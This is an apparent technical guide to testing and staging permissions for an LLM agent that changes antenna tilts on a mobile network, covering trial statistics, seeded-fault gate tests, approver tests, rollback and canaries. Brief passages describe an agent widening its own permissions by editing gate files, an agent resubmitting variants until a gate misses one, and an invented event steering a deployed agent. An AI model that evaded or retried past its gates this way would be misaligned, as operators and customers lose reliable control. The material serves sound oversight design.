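An agent that is safer than the limit can still fail the trial. If it makes a harmful proposal once in 1,460, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of making none in 2,190 proposals. Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time. If the carrier instead plans from the start for 4,600 proposals and allows two harmful ones, that second agent passes 97% of the time, but the trial takes more than twice as long.

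### Stopping at a good moment

The carrier has to choose a row of the table before the trial. Suppose it plans for 2,190 proposals, sees a harmful one, and extends the trial to 3,460, then to 4,600 after a second. Each extension gives a bad agent another chance to pass, so an agent exactly at the limit would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Restarting the count after every harmful proposal is worse. If the carrier waits for a clean run of 2,190, an agent exactly at the limit has about a 37% chance of producing one within a year. Any agent that isn't always harmful will eventually pass.

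A sequential test lets the carrier check the results as often as it likes, because it fixes the stopping rule in advance and allows for the repeated checks. One version compares how likely the record would be from a good agent, with a rate of 1 in 7,300, and from a bad one, with a rate of 1 in 730. Each clean proposal raises the ratio of the two by about 0.1%, and each harmful one divides it by ten. The carrier accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to one tenth. In practice, this means:

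- Accept after about 2,430 proposals if none is harmful, and add about 1,870 for each harmful one.
- Reject if there are two harmful proposals within the first 1,870, or three within the first 3,740.

Under this rule, the carrier accepts the bad agent at most 5% of the time and rejects the good one at most 10% of the time. A clean trial takes only 12 days longer than the fixed one, and the carrier usually rejects a very bad agent within weeks. The cell agent's two harmful proposals in 1,000 would have ended its trial.

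Developers will want to fix a rejected agent and try again. The count then has to start from zero, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. But if the fixes achieve nothing, each new attempt gives the same faulty agent another chance to pass by luck. The carrier can limit this risk by requiring more clean proposals on each attempt. It might allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing on the first attempt and halve that chance on each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three attempts would then need about 2,690, 3,200 and 3,710 clean proposals.

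### Testing the gate with planted faults

The figure of 2,190 assumes that the gate stops 90% of harmful proposals, which the carrier has to test separately. Engineers can seed faults by deliberately sending the gate harmful changes in a test environment, then count how many it stops. A gate that stops exactly 90% would stop 29 in a row less than 5% of the time ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$), so 29 seeded faults are enough if the gate stops them all. If it misses one, the carrier needs 46 in total, and if it misses two, the carrier needs 61.

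The gate's ordinary log cannot replace this test. Suppose the gate checks 1,000 real proposals, two of them harmful. If it approves both harmful proposals and blocks three safe ones, it is right 99.5% of the time but has stopped none of the harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records of this kind, which count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms. It finds that they can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

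Seeded faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. An engineer asked for a harmful tilt change may first think of an absurd one, such as ten degrees on the wrong antenna. The gate in the earlier example stops 99% of blatant errors and 81% of subtle ones. If all 29 seeded faults are blatant, it will pass the test about three times in four. If the agent's real errors are all subtle, the gate will then stop only 81% of them, and the agent will need about 4,160 clean proposals instead of 2,190. The carrier should take its seeded faults from harmful proposals that the agent has made offline and from engineers' past mistakes that got through review. The 29 faults should also be different mistakes, since variants of one mistake add little evidence.

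Even with good seeded faults, the limit on the agent's proposals and the limit on the gate each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be nearly 10%. To be 95% confident in both, the carrier has to divide a 5% chance of error between them. An equal split needs about 2,690 clean proposals and 36 seeded faults. An unequal split is better because a seeded fault takes minutes, while 20 proposals take a day. Allowing the gate 1% and the agent 4% needs 44 seeded faults and about 2,350 clean proposals, which saves 17 days.

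### Trials that are not independent

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. But software failures often cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several reasons. The inputs that trigger a fault tend to be close together, so a system that receives one is likely to receive more, and a first failure can corrupt the system's internal state. Similarly, if an LLM agent misreads a counter early in an incident, the error stays in its context, and every later action in that incident may depend on it.

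Suppose the cell agent takes five actions per incident, with a correlation of 0.3 between actions in the same incident. Roughly, this means that when one action is harmful, each of the others has about a 30% chance of being harmful too. The usual correction multiplies the required number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$$

where *m* is the number of actions per incident and *ρ* is the correlation. The 2,190 proposals become about 4,820, or eight months. For a clean run, 2.2 is the most that this correlation can cost, and the true factor may be lower, depending on how the failures cluster. Harmful proposals are too rare for the carrier to measure the correlation directly, but about one in eight of the agent's proposals was wrong in some way, and the carrier can measure how those cluster.

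Starting every incident with a fresh copy of the agent helps make the trials independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao accept independence as reasonable where a system rarely has to act and both it and its surroundings effectively reset between those occasions. A fresh start clears the agent's memory of the last incident, but it doesn't correct an outdated list of neighbouring cells, which can cause the same mistake in many incidents. The factor of 2.2 doesn't account for these repeated mistakes either.

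In their paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao also found cases where a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This is probably because, if outcomes come in long streaks, a clean trial may be a single streak, whereas scattered failures are evidence that the trial sampled varied conditions.

### The limits of testing

For very low failure rates, the required numbers become impossible. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software for which regulators or customers demand extreme reliability, such as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They show that if an assessor knows nothing about a program beforehand and it then runs for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

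$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If a system runs for a billion hours (more than 100,000 years) without failure, the chance that it will run for another billion without failure is still only 50%. They argue that better mathematics can't solve this because there is too little evidence.

The cell agent's limit is far less extreme, but after a clean year of 7,300 actions, the formula still gives it only an even chance of a second clean year. It would need 19 clean years to have a 95% chance that the next year is clean too.

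Comparing an agent with people takes even more trials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars are 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

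Under their formula, it would take about 216,000 changes, or 30 years, to show that an agent is 20% better than the engineers' invented rate of one harmful change in 1,750. This estimate is optimistic because nobody knows the human rate exactly, as Kalra and Paddock say of human drivers. The engineers' rate came from four harmful changes in 7,000, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 680 to 1 in 6,400.

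*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Simulation makes long tests practical. A radio simulator could run 21,900 actions in a few days, and the arithmetic would be the same. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that emulators have made very long tests feasible, but say that the doubt then shifts to the test software and whether it judges results correctly. They also object to readers who took a fixed numerical limit from their work of 20 years earlier. What testing can show depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required. Testing can provide much of the evidence needed for the cell agent's small tilt changes, but very little of the evidence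 needed for changes to the core.

### Using what is already known

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles driven. It argues that anyone building a self-driving car would take many precautions, which justify some confidence in the car before it drives.

Conservative Bayesian inference puts numbers on this. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor needs only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. The method then considers every detailed set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the most pessimistic. For the cell agent, suppose the carrier has confidence *θ* that the harmful-proposal rate is at most *ε* = 1 in 7,300, and wants to show that it is below *b* = 1 in 730. In the worst case, a good agent only just meets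 the target and a bad one only just misses the limit. After *n* clean proposals, the carrier's confidence that the agent is within the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

| Confidence before the trial | Clean proposals needed for 95% | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,510 | 176 |
| 50% | 2,390 | 119 |
| 80% | 1,260 | 63 |
| 90% | 610 | 30 |

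Strong prior evidence could cut the trial from 110 days to 63 or even 30, but a sceptical carrier would need longer than 110. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

Justifying the 80% is hard. Passing all 1,400 offline cases supports a limit of only about 1 in 470, even if the cases are independent and realistic. A good record with earlier agents is also limited evidence. Under a rule from Littlewood and Strigini, if the carrier's development process has succeeded four times out of four, the chance that it succeeds a fifth time is 5/6, or 83%. That would be enough for the 80% row, but "success" here means that each earlier agent truly had a rate below 1 in 7,300, and the carrier is unlikely to have shown that for any of them. The fifth agent would also have to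 be similar to the others, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

Prior evidence is therefore a partial answer. The most convincing evidence comes from a different kind of source, such as a proof that the tool can't send an out-of-range tilt. The developers' general confidence in their work is the least convincing.

### More gates and smaller mistakes

Another option is to add a second gate. If two gates each stop 90% of harmful proposals and their misses are unrelated, together they let through 1%. The agent would then be allowed one harmful proposal in 73, and showing that it stays within that limit would take 219 clean proposals, or 11 days.

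Their misses are probably related. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on such programs by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version, but how much to expect is less clear. Suppose the second gate misses half of what the first misses. Together they stop 95%, and the carrier needs about 1,095 clean proposals, or 55 days. That is still half the original time, so a second gate is worth having. The carrier should send the same seeded faults through both gates to measure how many the pair stops. Showing that it stops 95% takes 59 faults with none getting through both gates, and showing 99% takes 299.

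Reducing the harm from each mistake can help just as much and requires less trust in the software. The carrier could allow tilt changes only in the middle of the night, when a cell serves perhaps 200 customers instead of 2,000. A bad tilt that lasts ten minutes would then cause a tenth of the disruption. The carrier could accept ten such mistakes a year instead of one, though this calculation leaves out emergency calls. With a single gate, the agent would again need only 219 clean proposals, all from those hours.

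Littlewood and Strigini also recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability from software. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required.

Trials can't show that the worst outcomes are rare enough. If the carrier would tolerate one core outage caused by the agent in 100 years, it would need 2.2 million clean actions, or 300 years of them, to show that the agent meets that limit. The carrier has to deny the agent access to core equipment instead, and an engineer can check that restriction in an afternoon.

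### A new model version

A new model starts its count of clean trials from zero, even if the old model had reached 2,000. The carrier is counting rare failures, and a new model that is probably better on average could still have new ones. If the supplier releases a new version every three months, each version will have time for only about 1,800 proposals, and a 110-day trial would never finish.

Some of the old evidence may still count. Salako and Muhammad describe research that uses safe operation before a change to support claims about operation after it, assuming the change was an improvement. The carrier could replay all the old incidents with the new version of the cell agent and examine every proposal that differs. If the results justified 80% confidence before the trial, 1,260 clean proposals would be enough, and the trial would fit into three months. If they justified only 50%, the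 trial would again be too long, and the carrier would have to keep the old version for longer or skip some releases. The carrier also needs rules for which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

The gate needs new seeded faults as well, because its catch rate depends on which mistakes the model makes.

### Putting the argument together

A safety case is a written argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. It suits a situation like this one, where no single test is enough. One approach, Assurance 2.0, which Salako and Muhammad summarise, also requires the argument to deal explicitly with "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. A short version for the cell agent might look like this:

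| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 730 proposals is harmful | A shadow trial with a stopping rule set in advance | Reviewers miss harm; failures cluster; the trial had no winter |
| The gate stops at least 90% of harmful proposals | 44 different seeded faults, all stopped | Real errors are subtler; gate and agent share outdated data |
| No action can affect more than a few cells | Inspection of credentials and tool limits | Another account gives wider access |
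| The agent in use is the one tested | Dated model version, daily fixed cases | The supplier changes the model without notice |

The table makes a weak link harder to forget, but a well-written case can still persuade people of something false. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They calculate that even combining it rigorously brings only a modest gain. A reader should therefore look for defeaters that change the numbers.

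Several adjustments lengthen the cell agent's trial. Dividing the 5% between agent and gate raises it to 2,350 proposals, allowing for clusters multiplies that by up to 2.2, and allowing for missed harm divides it by 0.85. Together they require up to about 6,080 clean proposals, which extends the trial from 110 days to ten months. If the carrier allows changes only at night, reducing the harm from each mistake tenfold, the trial needs about 610 clean proposals, or one month.

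## Letting the agent act in stages

Shadow mode can't show how the cell agent responds to the effects of its own changes, so the carrier eventually has to let it act. The carrier can limit the damage by starting with changes that engineers approve one at a time.

The table continues the invented example. A revised cell agent is partway through its shadow trial for the night-time permission, which requires about 610 clean proposals.

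| Stage | Entry condition | What the carrier measures | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineers approve every change | 350 clean proposals in shadow mode; gates and rollback have passed their tests | Planted errors that approvers catch; time per review; each change's effect compared with the prediction | A harmful action, an unrecorded change or a falling catch rate: back to shadow mode |
| 2. The agent acts alone on 50 cells, at most five times a night | 610 clean proposals in all, including those from stage 1 | Dropped calls in the 50 cells and their neighbours; rollbacks; refused commands | A harmful action, two rollbacks in a day or an unrecorded change: back to approval |
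| 3. The agent acts alone on 150 cells, then on all 400 | Eight weeks at the previous size with no harmful action and a measurable benefit | The same, by vendor and type of cell, with a comparison group | The same events: back to approval, then the previous size |
| 4. A higher-impact class, such as restarting radio units | A new shadow trial and new rollback tests for that class | The worst outcomes of that class | A harmful action: back to proposals only. If the carrier can't get the evidence, it refuses at the start |

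Eight weeks on the 50 cells produce at most 280 changes. Even if all are harmless, that only supports an upper limit of about 1 harmful change in 93, while the night-time budget allows 1 in 730. Most of the evidence about rare harm therefore still comes from the shadow trial and the gate tests. An agent that causes harm at exactly the budgeted rate has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one harmful change during those eight weeks, so the operator should investigate a stop before rejecting the agent.

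### Gates outside the agent

All the stages use the same gates with different settings. Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. the agent proposes tilting an antenna down by one degree. It sends the proposal in a fixed format to a separate program, which holds the only credentials for the tilt tool and runs five checks.

| Gate | What it checks | A proposal it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check | The permission covers this tool, setting, cell and size of change | A tilt on a cell that serves a hospital |
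| Invariant check | Emergency calls stay reachable and every area keeps a signal, at each step | A tilt that uncovers a street while the neighbouring cell is down |
| Rate limit | The agent has changes left tonight and hasn't just changed a neighbour | A sixth change in one night |
| Change window | The hour is right and nobody is working on the site | Any change on New Year's Eve |
| Approval (stage 1) | An engineer has approved this exact change | A two-degree tilt, when the engineer approved one degree |

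Bilal and colleagues write the core of such a decision as

$$g(a, E, \Pi) = \mathbf{1}\{\Pi(a) = 1 \wedge \mathcal{I}(x \oplus a) = 1 \wedge \text{Integrity}(E) = 1\}$$

The gate allows an action only if the policy permits it, the network would still satisfy the invariants afterward, and the agent's evidence is consistent and has a known source. To check the invariants, the gate should fetch the network's state itself rather than take it from the agent's evidence.

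These checks have to run outside the agent because a rule in its instructions is only text that the model processes alongside tickets and logs that may contradict it. The gate's files need protection too, since an agent that can edit the list of permitted cells can extend its own permissions.

The rate limit should count refused proposals as well as executed ones. Suppose a gate misses 10% of harmful proposals, and an agent responds to each refusal by submitting a slightly different version. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 65%. Escalating an incident after two refusals removes most of this risk.

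Engineers may approve a change in the afternoon for the following night, so the software must repeat the automatic checks just before execution. If a check can't get its data, the gate should refuse the change. Rollbacks should be exempt from the change window and the rate limit, because a limit that blocks a sixth change could also block the reversal of the fifth. They should still go through the invariant check, in case a neighbouring cell has changed in the meantime.

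### Testing the approvers

An engineer who sees only the agent's explanation can judge little more than how convincing it sounds. Bilal and colleagues propose a review bundle containing the exact change, its preconditions, the check results, the canary plan, the rollback triggers and links to the evidence. The carrier can archive these bundles and later use them to test its approvers.

Research on automation supports such tests. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

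Rare errors are also harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. An approver who sees one harmful proposal in several hundred has a similar problem, though these rates don't carry over directly from images to change requests. Bilal and colleagues found no study focused on how people's oversight of an operational LLM agent changes over months of use.

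The carrier can measure its own approvers by planting wrong proposals among the real ones. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. For the cell agent, the test might run as follows:

1. Take wrong proposals from the agent's earlier trials and keep those that the software gates would approve. Approvers will never see the others in practice.
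2. Put them in ordinary review bundles, with matching dates and cell names.
3. Tell the engineers that the test is running, but not which proposals are planted.
4. Block every planted proposal from execution, whatever the engineer decides.
5. Record the decision, the time taken and which evidence the engineer opened.
6. Count the sound proposals that engineers refuse, since an approver could catch every planted error by refusing everything.

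Suppose engineers who aren't on duty do this during the shadow trial and catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 75%. If the carrier assumes the engineer catches only 43% of the harmful proposals that get past the software, the other 57% get through. The agent then needs only 57% of the 610 clean proposals, or about 350, before stage 1.

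Review times can help explain the result. The engineers might catch 5 of the 16 errors they review in under a minute and 19 of the 24 they spend longer on. That wouldn't prove that a compulsory three-minute wait helps, because some engineers may have taken longer after noticing something wrong. The carrier could test whether more time helps by giving half the approvers fewer proposals per shift and comparing the catch rates.

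The test should continue throughout stage 1. Planting two errors a day alongside about 20 real proposals makes errors more common, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high, and the rate could fall if the planting stopped. Bilal and colleagues expect junior engineers to be less able to spot plausible errors, so the carrier should also compare results by experience.

### Testing rollback

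A rollback is a change and can fail like any other. Bilal and colleagues call for an evaluation to specify in advance the guardrail metrics, the data that reveals a breach, the action that reverses the change and the time allowed. Their worked example allows 60 seconds for recovery. In that example, 90% of harmful changes trigger a rollback, but there are only 20 of them, so the true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. Showing that the cell agent meets its hard limit of 95% would take 59 harmful changes, all of them reversed.

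Each rollback test should end by checking that service has returned as well as that the setting has been restored, because AT&T's customers remained without service after the company had undone its error. The carrier should also run some tests with the agent switched off, because a rollback that depends on the agent may be unavailable when the agent is at fault.

Later changes also commonly complicate a rollback. Suppose the agent tilts one antenna down at 2:00, and at 3:00 an engineer reduces the power of a neighbouring cell, relying on the new tilt to limit interference. Restoring the first antenna at 4:00 produces a combination of settings that nobody has checked. The test should include such cases, and the correct response may be to escalate.

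A tilt change can't cut off the management connection, but a firewall or routing change can. The device then needs a timer that restores the old configuration unless someone confirms the new one. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, offers this as an optional feature called confirmed commit, with a default limit of ten minutes. A test of it has five steps:

1. Use a laboratory device with the same model and software version as the live one.
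2. Apply the change with the timer running.
3. Disconnect the management link before the confirmation arrives.
4. Leave the device alone until the timer expires.
5. Check through a separate connection that the old configuration, the management link and the customers' traffic have all returned, and record how long each took.

The team can then repeat the test on one live device in a maintenance window, with a technician on site. The team should also restart the device during the wait, because a saved configuration may not survive a restart. The most likely mistake is a script that sends the confirmation as soon as the device accepts the command, which stops the timer before anyone knows whether the change worked. The script should send the confirmation only after a check, such as a test call, has succeeded.

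### What a canary can detect

In stage 2 the agent acts alone on a canary of 50 cells. Suppose these cells carry 20,000 calls an hour during the day and normally drop 0.5% of them, or about 100. If calls are independent, the hourly count of dropped calls has a standard deviation of about 10, so an alarm set at three standard deviations above normal goes off at 130. If the drop rate doubles, the cells drop about 200 calls an hour, and the alarm is almost certain to go off within the hour.

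Smaller changes take much longer to detect. For an alarm at three standard deviations with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of calls needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(3 + 1.28)^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where *p* is the normal drop rate, *δ* is the rise, and 1.28 is the extra margin, in standard deviations, that gives 90% power. A rise from 0.5% to 0.55% takes about 365,000 calls, or 18 hours.

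| New drop rate | Calls needed | Time with 50 cells | Extra dropped calls by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Under 20,000 | Under an hour | Under 100 |
| 0.6% | 91,000 | 4.6 hours | 91 |
| 0.55% | 365,000 | 18 hours | 182 |
| 0.525% | 1.46 million | 3 days | 365 |

The small rise to 0.55% therefore causes more dropped calls before it triggers an alarm than a doubling that the carrier reverses within an hour. A larger canary would detect the rise sooner, but the number of extra dropped calls would be the same, because detecting it takes the same number of calls. Canary size matters more for sudden failures. If the counters update every 15 minutes, the carrier can lose 5,000 calls before anyone sees that 50 cells have failed completely, or 40,000 if 400 similar cells fail.

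The calculation assumes that the carrier knows the normal drop rate exactly. If it compares the canary with 50 similar cells instead, both groups vary by chance, and detecting a rise to 0.55% takes about 36 hours. Calls also aren't fully independent, since one storm can cut off many at once. If such bursts double the variance, the time doubles again. Even with independent calls, checking every hour produces about 12 false alarms a year.

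The total number of dropped calls across 50 cells can hide damage to one. An average cell handles 400 calls an hour and drops two. If a bad tilt doubles the drop rate in one such cell, the total rises from 100 to 102 an hour, which nobody would notice. With so few drops, even that cell's own counter takes about 12 hours to show the doubling reliably.

This is a serious problem for the night-time permission, because its lower budget for clean proposals assumed that a bad tilt would last ten minutes and affect only 200 customers. At a tenth of the daytime traffic, a doubling in one cell at 2 a.m. probably wouldn't be clear until early evening, after the cell had served its full 2,000 customers. The carrier needs a faster signal, such as automatic test calls or the signal-strength reports that phones send far more often than they drop calls. If it can't detect a bad tilt before morning, it shouldn't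 count the tenfold reduction in harm.

### Wider reach and refusal

The agent's permission can grow to 150 cells and then 400, but each step needs its own review because the new cells may have different antennas, terrain or traffic. At Rogers, early successes lowered the risk rating of later steps, which shouldn't happen here. The carrier can choose the 150 cells to include every type in the full list, and wait for at least one large event, such as a football match, before expanding to 400.

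Raising the nightly limit is a separate decision from adding cells, because 20 changes a night can interact in ways that five didn't. The carrier should make one change at a time, because if it does both in the same week, it won't know which change caused a problem.

Letting the agent take a new class of action is a bigger step than extending its reach again. Bilal and colleagues divide permitted repairs into low-risk actions, which have well-tested rollback paths, and high-risk ones, which can have lasting side effects. Tilt changes belong in the low-risk group. Restarting a radio unit can't be reversed, so the carrier has to limit the damage in other ways. For example, it could permit one restart at a time, only where neighbouring cells cover the area and a technician can reach the site. Even then, the agent's good record with tilts is weak evidence that it knows when to restart a unit.

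If the carrier concludes that no realistic trial could justify a permission, as with core routing, it should record why it refused, what would change the decision, and what the agent may still do, such as propose routing changes. This record makes it harder for someone to grant the permission later merely because the agent has done well at easier work.

### Measuring the benefit

A canary may show that the agent does no obvious harm, but the carrier also wants to know whether it does better than the engineers. To test this, the carrier can divide similar districts at random between the agent and a control group, where engineers continue their normal work. This is a stronger test than comparing dropped calls before and after the agent starts, because traffic and weather also change over time. The carrier should assign whole districts, since changing an antenna's tilt affects neighbouring cells,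 and keep every district in its assigned group even if the agent escalates most problems there.

Suppose the agent reduces the drop rate from 0.5% to 0.45%. If all calls were independent, a test comparing two groups with 20,000 calls an hour each would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference after about 20 hours, with a 5% risk of a false positive. In practice, the gap in drop rate between two groups of districts varies from day to day. If the standard deviation of that daily gap is 0.1 percentage points, the same test takes about 42 days.

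A carrier with too few similar districts to compare can alternate periods with the agent on and off in the same place. For example, it might choose four of eight weeks at random for the agent. If the agent has no effect, the chance that its four weeks are the four best is 1 in 70. The agent's tilt settings stay in place after it is turned off, so the carrier has to restore the engineers' settings before each "off" week and ignore the first day after every switch. This design doesn't suit changes with long-lasting effects.

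Both designs are useful for deciding whether the benefit is worth the remaining risk and the resources all the checks require. They measure rare harm poorly because it might not occur in either group.

### What operators have published

Agents that act on live networks seem to be less common than public announcements suggest. TelecomTV's AI-Native Telco Index assessed 56 operators on evidence published by 30 June 2026, and counted a deployment only if the operator had published evidence that it was running (TelecomTV, *New report identifies the AI-native telco frontrunners*, 2026). The index found few genuinely agentic systems in production (Pearce, *Deploying agentic AI in live networks*, 2026). *Agentic AI in telecoms*, by the consultancy STL Partners, places telecom agents only in areas such as billing and field maintenance, which don't need real-time network operations.

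The clearest public exception is the RAN Guardian Agent, which Deutsche Telekom announced as live in November 2025. One part searches public websites and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd and recommends changes. A third makes the changes, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. The company describes these actions as autonomous. The only performance figure it gives is that processes that took about an hour now take a few minutes. The announcement doesn't include the number of changes, errors or rollbacks, the limits on changes, or the share that people approve.

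RAN Guardian also starts from text that outsiders can write. The agent automatically verifies the events it finds, but the announcement doesn't explain how. An invented concert might lead the agent to move capacity away from people who need it. A carrier with a similar system could limit the damage by capping how much capacity the agent can move for one event.

BT has worked with Amazon Web Services on agents that find the causes of faults and assess which customers are affected. ZenML's *Autonomous Network Operations Using Agentic AI* (2025), a second-hand case study, describes a staged approach in which operators at first review an agent's recommendations before they are carried out, and more decisions become automatic as results confirm them. BT tracks false positives, missed faults, escalations and operators' satisfaction, but the case study gives no figures in its summary of early results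 and doesn't specify which actions, if any, an agent may already take alone.

BT makes about 11,000 network changes a week. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 2,750 hours a week, or about 69 full-time engineers. An operator of that size can't have people fully review every change if agents take over much of the work. But at the cell agent's daytime limit of one harmful action in 7,300, 11,000 changes a week would cause about 78 harmful actions a year, so a rate that is acceptable for one small agent may be far too high for a whole network.

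Other operators are at earlier stages. O2 Telefónica's Network Operations Agent recommends diagnostic steps and possible solutions to engineers, according to RCR Wireless News' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026). The company wants to process more tickets automatically but gives no accuracy figure for the agent. The company's reported 10% electricity saving in its antenna network comes from separate AI systems.

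Philippe Ensarguet of Orange describes a path from assisting people to recommending actions, then acting within defined boundaries, and finally coordinating work across domains. Operators must earn trust and prove business value at each step, according to the summary in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). The order is sensible, but the summary gives no thresholds for advancing and doesn't specify what Orange's agents may do alone today. The NGMN Alliance, an association of operators and suppliers, has a similar scale of five adoption levels, each tied to a company's technology, skills and culture, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks*. These levels help a carrier judge its own readiness, but they don't test a particular agent.

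Verizon is further along with automated radio changes, though it is unclear whether they involve LLM agents. In November 2026 it announced the nationwide deployment of an Ericsson controller that runs applications for managing the radio network. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that one of Verizon's own applications already removes manual work from handovers for fixed wireless customers. Verizon mentions significant gains in throughput and efficiency from a live demonstration but gives no figures for those gains or for harm. A conventional program may suit such well-defined work better, so a carrier should compare one with an LLM before choosing.

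The research literature has a similar gap. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 operational systems. Of the eight that only read data or diagnose faults, six were connected to production. Of the five that can draft or make changes, only one had evidence from an operational case, and the other four ran in controlled settings. None had an independently assessed rollback mechanism. The sample is too small to estimate how common such safeguards are, but it supports the paper's conclusion that there is less assurance evidence for agents with more authority.

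Operators may have much better evidence than they publish. Some have commercial reasons to keep error rates private, and a public list of failed safeguards could help an attacker. But unpublished results can't help another carrier decide. Operators also need the evidence themselves. Pearce (2026) argues in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that it's hard to know how much autonomy to allow without proof of what an agent did and whether it stayed within its limits. A carrier considering a supplier's agent should ask how many changes it has made without approval, how many caused harm, how many the gates blocked and how many rollbacks failed. If the supplier can't answer, the carrier should start by requiring approval for every change, however long the agent has been running elsewhere.

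## Keeping, changing or withdrawing the permission

The cell agent's permission depends on tests of one model, with one set of instructions and tools, in the network as it was at the time. All of these change. A supplier replaces the model, an engineer rewrites the instructions, a vendor updates its base stations, and a new housing estate brings traffic to a quiet cell. Such changes make the old results a weaker guide to what the agent will do next, even if they don't make it worse. A permission should therefore have an expiry date, and some changes should end it sooner.

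### Changes the carrier may not notice

A carrier knows when it changes its own instructions or tools, but a supplier can change a hosted model without notice, and a dated model name may not prevent this. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in one dated version of GPT-4o that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was zero in all eight runs in June, with the same protocol and model name. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update. Although this is a single case and outsiders can't confirm the cause, it is a good reason to keep running the daily fixed cases after the shadow trial ends.

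*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) also reports a suspected silent change, based on a database function from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. This is weaker evidence, since a model's output can vary from day to day even when the model hasn't changed. The paper's comparisons between models are more useful. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required a fixed data format changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra metadata. If the cell agent started doing that, the gate would be unable to read its commands, even if its diagnoses were as good as before.

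*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when an agent gets a new model version, the organisation should immediately suspend the agent, discard the record of normal behaviour used for monitoring, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. The top two risk tiers get no exemptions. This rule is sensible for any agent that can change a network, and it need not interrupt work if the old version stays available while the new one runs in shadow mode. The carrier's contract should therefore require notice before the supplier retires a version.

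### What to test again

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen regression suite, a fixed set of important cases and past failures. The team reruns it whenever the model, the instructions, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of cases from changed conditions, which a frozen suite can't contain. It also offers a simple measure of how much an update changes behaviour:

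$$D = \frac{n_{\text{changed}}}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of test cases, and $n_{\text{changed}}$ is the number in which the new version chooses a different type of outcome from the old one, such as escalating instead of acting. If 98 of the cell agent's 1,400 offline cases change in this way, *D* is 7%. Some of the changes may be improvements, so engineers have to inspect the 98 cases. They should also run the old version twice, because if 5% of cases differ between those runs, most of the 7% is probably ordinary variation.

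*RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes within one type of outcome. For example, two versions that tilt the same antenna in opposite directions would count as agreeing. A carrier can avoid this by including the cell and the direction in its definition of the outcome.

In the table, "proposal" marks rules that are the author's own, because no source sets them.

| Change | Evidence it weakens | What to do | Origin of the rule |
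|---|---|---|---|
| New or silently altered model | Nearly all of it, including the gate's catch rate | Suspend that version and validate it again | *Recursive Governance* |
| | | Include new seeded faults and a new shadow trial | Proposal |
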